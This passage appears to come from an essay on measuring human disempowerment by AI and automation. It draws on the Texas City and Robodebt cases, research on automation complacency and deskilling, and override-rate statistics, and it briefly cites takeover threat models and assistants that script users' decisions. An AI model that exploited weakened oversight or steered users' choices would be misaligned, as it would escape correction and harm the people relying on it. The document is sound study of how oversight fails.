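Many of these measures are hard to collect, especially for whole societies. Most organizations don't decide important matters by a formal vote, so nobody can simply count their coalitions, and companies have little reason to publish the share of decisions they leave to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which reports the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, concentrated on individuals because that was practical to investigate. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment also became more common over time in data from user feedback, although the study could not establish why. Its findings provide little evidence about who sets the options in a ministry or a company. A single organization can collect these measures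 about itself more easily, because it holds its own contracts, permissions and staffing records.

The measures may also count useful delegation as lost control. If an office successfully automates small claims, fewer people will make decisions, the program will supply more of the options, and reversing course will take longer. But the office's managers may have more time for the decisions they care about.

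Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. Managers at the claims office could test their control at the higher level by changing a goal, such as paying flood victims within three days, and seeing whether payments change as they intended. If they can do this without the vendor's consent, they have delegated the payments but kept control of the policy. If every such change takes a year or isn't carried out as they asked, they have lost some control even if each payout is correct.

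Reversibility matters for the same reason. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Having little influence at one point in time is not enough, and neither is dependence by itself. Few factories could run without electricity, but their owners still decide what to make. A recovery time of several years should worry the claims office most if its managers are also finding it harder to change what the program does.

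Even the test of changing a goal can miss a loss of control, because it takes the managers' choice of goal as given. If managers learn about their customers only from the program's summaries, they may ask for faster payments because the summaries include delays but omit unfair denials. The office would carry out their instructions perfectly, and the test would show that the managers were in control.

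## Do results get worse before control is lost?

Managers who see only flattering summaries will eventually learn the truth if enough customers go unpaid or enough equipment breaks. The results view depends on them learning it while they can still restore control. Some of the best evidence on the timing comes from disasters that had little to do with AI, because investigators later worked out which figures managers had watched and which they had ignored.

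Industrial accidents are relevant because safety engineers also think in terms of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these engineers' methods to AI. In this method, people control a system as long as they keep it within set limits, such as a maximum liquid level in a tank. They can therefore lose control many times before anyone gets hurt, as operators did at a Texas oil refinery.

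### An explosion after a record injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded at 1:20 p.m. The explosion and fires killed 15 people in or near office trailers, injured 180 and caused losses of over $1.5 billion, according to the 2007 report of the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

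BP had judged safety at its Texas City refinery mainly by the injury rate. In July 2004 the site reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety so far that year might also be the best ever. He also told them that the site had made over $1 billion in profit the year before. Three workers had died there in 2004, but BP increased the site's bonuses. A senior safety executive told investigators that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at the refinery but did not because injury rates were improving.

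Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls. Explosions have other causes, such as corroded pipes and broken alarms, and they are too rare to affect the rate in a normal year. A refinery can therefore lower its injury rate by enforcing the use of seat belts and harnesses while its equipment decays. The refinery also kept figures on process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, and most of these looked much worse than the injury rate.

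| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other escapes of material | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Process-safety action items closed (target 90%) | 95% | not given | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's employees, interviewed 112, and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among them. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

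After the accident BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. It found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. In 2003 BP's safety staff had told a board committee that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but their next annual report included neither. Managers also seem to have combined data from different refineries before passing them to executives, which made a trend at any one site harder to see. BP had already acknowledged, after three incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, that injury rates could create a false sense of security.

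This is strong evidence that a headline figure can improve while control declines, but some other results at Texas City got worse first. By August 2004, process accidents at the site had caused $136 million in losses that year, over 90% of the total for all of BP's refineries. Someone who favors judging by results could fairly say that BP was watching the wrong results.

The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they were. The Baker Panel found that serious departures from safe practice were tolerated at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one had suffered a disaster on this scale. These signs would have helped BP decide where to intervene, but BP could not have used them to predict which refinery would explode, or when.

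The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, had an even better injury record. On April 20, 2010, executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day. That evening the well blew out, killing 11 people. Hours earlier, the crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. The case confirms that an injury record reveals little about the risk of a blowout. It is weaker evidence of a gradual decline, because many of the critical mistakes concerned a single well.

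### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme the government removed human checks on purpose, so the order of events is easier to establish. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, had long checked recipients' reported earnings against tax records. Each year its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the cases most likely to involve an overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide pay details. This account comes from the report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview.

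Under Robodebt, software sent recipients letters with the tax figure and instructions to explain any discrepancy online. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. If a recipient didn't reply or give an acceptable explanation, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would divide her $26,000 by 26 fortnights and attribute $1,000 of income to each fortnight she was unemployed. An officer who phoned her employer would have found the mistake in minutes. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the method was also illegal.

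Cabinet approved Robodebt partly on the basis of forecasts. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself. The proposal was for 866,857 reviews covering three years of earnings, with expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. Once the scheme was running, a wrong debt added as much to the money recovered as a correct one, unless the recipient got it overturned. The department's main measure of success therefore counted undetected errors as savings.

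Warnings came before, during and after the launch.

| When | Warning or response |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of the people contacted respond |
| September 2016 | The department starts sending 20,000 letters a week |
| December 2016 | News outlets report wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service writes to the minister about them |
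| January 2017 | The department's figures show that 76% of people in the online system, 99,404 in all, have debts based on averaging |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman finds faults in the system but accepts that it is lawful |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of the averaging process break the law |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely on averaged income |

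The harm from Robodebt became public about three months after the full launch, and the government took almost three more years to stop. In the meantime, a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

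The outside check failed partly because officials gave misleading information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in another department in 2015, while the proposal for cabinet was being prepared, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on its recommendations about usability, transparency and fairness. An organization can evidently carry out most of its overseer's recommendations without fixing its main fault.

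The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Information Age, a magazine for IT professionals, reports that the Commission also found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations, including that departments document the assumptions behind forecast savings, that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff, and that a public body audit automated decisions.

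Robodebt supports the view that control depends on an institution's structure more than it supports the search for earlier indicators. The department had bad news early enough to prevent most of the harm, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on it.

### Why results lag

Severe failures are usually so rare that a clean record proves little. Suppose that each decision has the same chance p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that n decisions pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so such values of p are implausible. The highest plausible value satisfies

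(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 decisions without a disaster, an organization can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

The same rule applies to years of operation. To show that a refinery's annual risk of a major explosion is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need 3,000 refinery-years without one. BP's five US refineries would have taken 600 years to reach that total. If the true risk had tripled to 3 in 1,000, the chance that none of the five had a major explosion in the following year would still have been 98.5%.

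Even this rule sets the limit too low for an organization whose staff are losing control, because it assumes that the risk stays constant. If alert reviewers made the first 9,500 of the 10,000 decisions and inattentive ones made the last 500, only the last 500 are evidence about the current staff. The limit is then 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 20 times the limit calculated from all 10,000.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice a failure. If an organization discovers only a share d of its failures, the limit becomes 3/(n·d). An office that discovers one in ten of its serious errors can conclude only that the rate is below 0.3% after 10,000 apparently clean decisions. For Robodebt, d was small at first. According to an answer to the Parliament of Australia, the Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the scheme's debts between November 2016 and March 2017. That is about one complaint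 for every 300 people who already had debts based on averaging by January. Many recipients didn't know that a debt existed until a collector called, and the notices didn't explain the calculation. Someone who counted complaints would have greatly underestimated the number of wrong debts.

Improvements in a system can also hide a decline in human review. In the claims office, final errors fell while the examiners stopped checking the program's work, and rose only when the program got worse. By then, examiners who had lost their skill might need months of retraining.

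### What the process industries measure now

The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records that, after the Texas City explosion, the agency asked BP to ensure that senior executives used both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. It also asked the American Petroleum Institute (the industry's trade association) and the United Steelworkers union to work on a common standard. The institute published a four-tier standard, API RP 754, in 2010.

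| Tier | What a company counts | Type | Can outsiders compare companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences | Lagging | Yes |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Lagging | Yes |
| 3 | Demands on the safety systems, such as a tower exceeding its safe level | Mostly leading | No |
| 4 | Whether people do the required safety work, such as inspections and training | Leading | No |

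Companies report the first two tiers as rates per hour worked, and they must include contractors, who can make up half the workforce. The CSB points out that only these two tiers are standardized. So regulators and the public can compare companies on how often control has already failed, but not on the indicators meant to warn of failure.

HSG254, guidance that the UK's Health and Safety Executive published in 2006, instead recommends "dual assurance", meaning that a company chooses a leading and a lagging indicator for each important safeguard. For relief valves, which release excess pressure, the leading indicator might be the share of tests done on time, and the lagging indicator might be the number of valves that fail when tested. If all the tests are on time but many valves still fail, the company is testing too rarely or repairing badly. An organization that uses AI could similarly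 pair the share of cases in which reviewers open the evidence with the share of planted errors they catch.

There is little evidence that leading indicators predict major accidents, largely because such accidents are so rare. If 140 plants exploded on average once in 1,000 years each, and the half with poor indicators exploded twice as often as the others, researchers would need about 70 explosions to have a good chance of confirming the difference. That would take nearly 500 years. A more practical test is whether the indicators predict smaller releases, but that helps only if small and large releases have the same causes.

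Overall death counts don't settle the question either. The Texas Tribune counted at least 64 deaths of energy company workers in the decade before the Texas City explosion and at least 58 in the decade after. Chance could easily explain a difference of six, and the new standard existed for only about half of the second decade.

Texas City's own records show how a leading indicator can mislead. The total number of overdue inspections was lower in 2004 than in 2002, in large part because overdue relief-valve inspections fell from 1,191 to 263. But over the last year of that period, overdue tank inspections rose from 9 to 342. None of these counts covered the instruments that gave operators false readings on the day of the explosion. At BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, the data showed almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants found several vessels and many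 pipes overdue for inspection.

Some people in the industry still judged safety by injury rates. The steelworkers' union surveyed 51 refineries and found that 90% had at least one hazard like those at Texas City. According to Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, an adviser to the American Petroleum Institute disputed that the problem was industrywide, citing refineries' low injury rates in 2008.

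### When smaller failures give warning in time

People who trust results can reply that nobody has to wait for an explosion. Disasters usually follow many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but happened not to. Near misses are results too, and there are more of them to count. At Texas City, leaks rose by 94 between 2002 and 2003. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30 between two counts of that size, so by the end of 2003, almost 15 months before the explosion, managers had good statistical reason to think that something had changed. (Better reporting could also have raised the count, but other evidence suggests that the refinery reported too little.)

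The more common an event is, the sooner a manager can tell from a count that its rate has risen. Suppose the true rate of near misses doubles between two periods of equal length. If the first period contained about 12 near misses, the manager has roughly an even chance of distinguishing the increase from ordinary variation. A refinery with 33 leaks a month could notice a doubling within weeks. For the same chance, a plant with one near miss a year would need about 12 years of data from before the change and another 12 from after it.

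To warn of a disaster, near misses must also share its causes. Earlier overflows help predict whether a tower will overflow in a way that falls from ladders don't. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the Texas City tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, according to the CSB, and in nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. By the safety engineers' definition, operators had repeatedly lost control of the tower without any visible harm.

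But nobody reported these events as safety problems. The unit had eight earlier incidents involving the vent system. Three were missing from every BP database, and only two led to a safety investigation. According to the refinery's own safety plan, staff were not reporting everything because they feared the consequences. Near misses can warn an organization only if people can report them without punishment and someone with the power to stop the work reads the reports.

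Dividing the results more finely can also give an earlier warning. BP's executives would have learned more from a separate leak count for each refinery than from a combined one. In Robodebt, the department could have separated debts that a recipient or employer had confirmed from debts based only on averaging. Checking 200 averaged debts against real payslips would have shown within weeks how many were wrong, and officials could have done this during the 2015 pilots, before the full launch. However, each group must be large enough to show a trend, and someone has to choose the right division before knowing where the problem is.

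Even a good reporting system may fail if only the reviewers can recognize a near miss. In the claims office, a near miss is an error that an examiner catches, so the count fell when the examiners stopped checking. The refinery didn't have this problem, because its computers stored the tower's level at every startup whether or not the operators were paying attention. Its managers could have found the overflows at any time if they had looked at those records.

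## Does supervising reliable automation weaken attention and skill?

The claims office example assumed that examiners catch fewer errors as the program improves. Long before current AI existed, psychologists were studying whether this happens. They studied both lost attention, when people could still spot errors if told to look, and lost skill, when they could not spot them even then.

### Bainbridge's ironies

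The classic argument that automation weakens both attention and skill concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave the operators with the rest. The operators then mostly watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge argued that after years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know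 the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do in an emergency.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A company also usually automates a task because the machine does it better, so the operator often can't check each decision and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Those results can be misleading, because a control system can compensate for a growing fault and keep the readings normal until the fault is too large to correct.

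Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that plants then relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. If so, a company could get good results for years from skills it no longer teaches. She argued from other people's studies and did not measure how quickly attention or skill declines.

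### Missed faults in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people that tested whether supervising reliable automation weakens attention. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes a similar experiment with 24 people in detail.

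Each participant did three tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task was to supervise a program that monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the program detected one, a red light came on and the program fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

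For half the participants, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the program was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

The two groups had been about equally good at spotting faults without the program, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes with it. In each of the next 11 ten-minute periods, people with the changeable program caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their catch rate rose above 80% after the fourth period, while the rate for people with the constant program stayed low. The researchers shut the program off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with the constant program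 then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

This experiment is good evidence that automation with constant reliability can reduce attention within half an hour, but weaker evidence that more reliable automation reduces it more. Among people with a constant program, performance did not differ significantly between those whose program missed seven faults in every period and those whose program missed two. The subgroups were so small that the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference. Both programs were also far less reliable than the systems that organizations now supervise. The researchers expected the same problem at 99% reliability or more, but did not test this.

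In the 1993 paper's other experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So the people in the first experiment seem to have missed faults because they were busy with the joystick and the pumps.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, built a general account on such findings. They argue that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend to the ones they must do manually and neglect the one the machine is doing. Some of this shift may be sensible, as the earlier argument about optimal monitoring implies. This neglect leads to two types of error. An examiner makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged receipt because the program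 did not flag it, and an error of commission if she follows the program's advice to reject a valid claim.

Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. A claims office therefore can't rely on a memo telling examiners to be careful, or assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed. It can reduce the competition for examiners' attention. The office should expect examiners to miss more if they also have to answer the phone and meet a quota while they review files. It can record how much other work they have before anyone counts an error.

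### Is it harder to recover when more of the work is automated?

Organizations also differ in how much of a task they automate. One insurance claims program might only gather documents, another might also assess the damage, and a third might propose a payout or pay it. If people recover less well from failures as a system takes on more of these steps, the list of automated steps would be a leading indicator of lost control.

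A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports this idea. It ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated and correlated that ranking with how well people performed. A rank correlation of 1 means each step up in automation improved performance, and −1 means each step made it worse. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, but −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29. The harm was most likely where automation went from helping people analyze information to choosing an action for them. In the claims office, that would be the step from assessing the damage to proposing a payout.

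In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning deny that these results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments included non-students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator at four levels of automation. More automation improved their awareness of the plant, contrary to the meta-analysis, and had no effect on their routine performance or workload.

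Each side can account for the other's findings. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but think large plants behave in ways no such model can predict. Researchers who favor the meta-analysis can answer that single experiments are usually small and compare different ranges of automation, so one finding of no effect proves little. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the model of a trade-off between routine performance and recovery, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of it can address some doubts about its use in design.

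Neither side has much evidence about how well people recover from automation failures. Only nine of the 18 experiments tested recovery. Four of the 18 studied people other than students, and only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, tested recovery. It found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning report no results on recovery for their nuclear operators. The evidence that more automation makes recovery harder therefore comes almost entirely from students, and the evidence that professionals are unaffected is a single null result. An organization that depends on its staff to take over would learn more from its own drills than from either side's evidence.

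A single score for the level of automation would be a poor indicator for another reason. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on airlines that defined strict levels and then dropped them, because pilots switch the parts of an autopilot system on and off in many combinations. The claims office would do better to list each step the program performs and note when the program starts to choose actions.

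### Physicians and an AI that got worse

Monitoring four gauges in a flight simulation is very different from exercising professional judgment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with medical training would notice an AI system failing. The researchers call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students; the others were 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation.

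The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer, and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. Designers often suggest this second procedure, called cognitive forcing, because someone who has already examined the evidence should find it easier to reject bad advice.

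| Recordings | AI correct | Participants' final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 90% | 81% |
| Last ten | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, participants' final answers were less accurate than the AI's recommendations. To end up at 81%, participants must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the incorrect one. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the share of correct final answers, 58%, is also the share of wrong recommendations that participants caught. That is much better than the AI's own accuracy but only a little better than a coin toss.

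Schlicker and colleagues had predicted a benefit from cognitive forcing, which here meant having participants answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. The trial found no sign of one. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points, so the trial doesn't show that cognitive forcing does harm.

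The first answers of participants who had the AI did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so these participants had neither stopped listening nor forgotten how to classify a heart sound. From the second block on, however, people using the AI did worse than people working unaided. In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to agree with the AI was replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Participants using the AI had become less confident in their own first answers by the third block, but their trust in the AI fell significantly only in the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Participants were not told the correct answer after each recording, so someone who disagreed with the AI had no easy way to find out which answer was wrong.

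Afterwards, only six of the 48 people mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked them directly about changes.

The trial was limited to isolated recordings, with no patient to examine. The AI's reliability only fell, so the researchers cannot rule out order effects, and the mismatched pictures may account for part of the result in the last block. The trial also provides little evidence on whether long experience with a reliable system causes complacency, since the AI was reliable for only ten recordings and no comparison group had an AI that stayed reliable. It does show that people can follow a failing system even when their attention and skill are intact.

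Asking for a first answer may still be worthwhile as a measurement. Suppose that physicians alone are right 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right with probability r, their first answers will disagree with it in a share of cases equal to

0.25·r + 0.75·(1 − r)

This is 30% when the AI is 90% accurate, 45% when it is 60% accurate and 75% when it is always wrong. No single physician is likely to notice the change over ten patients, but a hospital that pooled a few hundred cases would see it without knowing the correct diagnoses. The hospital could also count how often physicians abandon their first answers, which would show whether they are deferring more. These checks take time. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

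### Skills that fade or never form

Researchers have to observe people working without AI to detect lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) could do this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* because four Polish clinics that had adopted AI still performed some colonoscopies without it. The software marks possible adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without the software.

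Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of six percentage points in the detection rate, although the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors knew that the software was off, so they can't have been leaving the search to it, as a complacent supervisor would. They may have lost skill, or developed a habit of scanning less thoroughly while waiting for a mark to appear. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also have contributed. It did not follow the doctors through a long period without AI, so it could not establish whether their detection rate would recover.

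People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The AI users finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz afterwards, they averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the ability a reviewer needs most.

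Participants who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The trial covered one short session and tested people immediately, so it can't show how much either group would know after a month of work. Still, it supports Bainbridge's concern about the generation of operators who follow those who once did the work manually. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the similar example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when the lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission.

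### What it costs to keep people checking

Some reviewers may be able to catch errors but find that it isn't worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

A simplified version of the claims office shows how this can happen. Suppose that managers can't see how carefully an examiner checks a file, but they do learn later whether an error got through. They therefore pay her a bonus b for every file that turns out to be free of errors. Careful checking costs her effort worth c. It improves her chance of the bonus only if the program made an error and she would catch it, which has probability p·h. She will check only if

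b·p·h > c

If c is $2 and h is 80%, the bonus has to be more than $25 a file when the program is wrong 10% of the time, $125 when it is wrong 2% of the time, and $1,250 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time. The office would have to pay this on nearly every file, since nearly every file is correct.

According to Wharton's summary, a rational organization may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Any of these could be worse than a strong system with attentive reviewers.

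The office could instead pay $1,250 for each error that an examiner catches. At the 0.2% error rate, this would cost about $2 a file on average. But she could then collect every reward by rejecting every file, so the office would also have to penalize false overrides. Bastani and Cachon favor AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If the program's errors all fell in a known tenth of the files, the error rate there would be 2%. The office could then pay just over $125 for each error caught in those files and leave the rest unchecked.

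This argument about incentives does not measure how much attention real reviewers lose, but it suggests a different remedy from the psychological experiments. If examiners have stopped checking because they gain too little from it, better pay could restore their attention at once, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to expect that from training or instructions. Neither pay nor instructions would immediately restore a lost skill.

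### How quickly attention and skill return

A separate experiment in the 1992 report is somewhat encouraging about attention. In it, 18 people did the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of the tasks automated for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. When they took a task back, they did not perform it significantly worse than before. Short spells of automation therefore seem to do little damage, but the experiment did not test what happens after months.

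*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that regularly handing control back to operators can also prevent complacency, and presents a computer model that reproduces this effect and several others from the experiments. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Such practice should protect both attention and skill. She warned against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry the same risk if reviewers mistake them for the program's own.

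Once attention has lapsed, it may return only partly. In the gauge experiment, people who had grown used to the constant program were still behind 20 minutes after it shut off, even though they faced 16 faults every ten minutes. Examiners who see one bad file in 500 would get far fewer reminders to pay attention. Neither the colonoscopy study nor the programming trial measured how long skill takes to recover.

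AI agents may weaken both attention and skill further. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished and has to keep approving steps for the agent to continue. The agent produces plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to them. They also get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers train later agents on users' responses, a careless approval could reinforce a mistake, and overseers would then see more mistakes of that kind.

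They recommend that developers build in pauses at important steps, and that employers rotate overseers and preserve their skills. Their claim that overseeing agents degrades the overseer is plausible, but they base it on combined findings from many settings. Researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months to test it directly, checking at intervals how many errors they catch and how well they do the work unaided.

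An employer can track one part of the decline without waiting for such a study. The claims office could count how many of its examiners have ever settled claims without the program, and how recently. If it hires only people who have always worked with the program, that number will fall as the other examiners retire, possibly years before the loss of skill leads to a bad month.

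## What a low override rate does and does not show

Few employers keep track of who last did the work without the program, but many can look up how often their staff override it. A low rate can mean that staff are approving the program's output without checking it, as critics tend to conclude, or that the program works well, as its owners tend to conclude.

### Two offices with the same override rate

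At the start, the claims program was wrong 10% of the time. The examiners caught 80% of its errors and overrode 2% of its correct recommendations, so they overrode 9.8% of recommendations in all. Suppose that this rate later falls to about 3.6%. The program may have improved until it was wrong only 2% of the time:

2% × 80% + 98% × 2% = 3.56%

Or the program may be no better than before, while the examiners now catch only 17.6% of its errors:

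10% × 17.6% + 90% × 2% = 3.56%

| In 10,000 claims | The program improved | The examiners checked less |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 356 | 356 |
| Overrides that were right | 160 | 176 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 824 |
| Final errors | 236 | 1,004 |

The office with careless examiners makes over four times as many errors as the office with the better program. Its manager would not find this out by studying the overrides, because 49% of them were right, compared with 45% in the other office. The difference is in the 9,644 recommendations that nobody overrode, of which about 8.5% were wrong in the office with careless examiners and 0.4% in the other.

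A low override rate does set a limit on how many errors people can have caught. If R is the override rate, p the share of recommendations that are wrong and h the catch rate, then

h ≤ R/p

because examiners cannot catch more errors than the number of recommendations they override. If an audit finds that the program is wrong 10% of the time and examiners override 3.56% of its recommendations, they catch at most 36% of its errors, even if every override is right. A low rate is therefore strong evidence against the reviewers when someone has shown independently that the system is often wrong.

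### Spanish police and Polish job centers

When a woman reports her partner or former partner for violence, Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program assigns one of five levels, from no apparent risk to extreme risk. The level determines how the police protect the woman, from advice on looking after herself to permanent surveillance. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (2018), a book from Spain's Interior Ministry, the program then prompts the officer to accept the level or to choose another and give reasons, and officers accept it about 95% of the time.

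*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022), produced without access to the program's code or data, treats the 5% override rate as a sign that officers are delegating their judgment to the program. They may be, but the rate can't establish that. Officers could be catching every error if the program is wrong in 5% of cases or fewer, but they catch at most a quarter of its errors if it is wrong in 20%.

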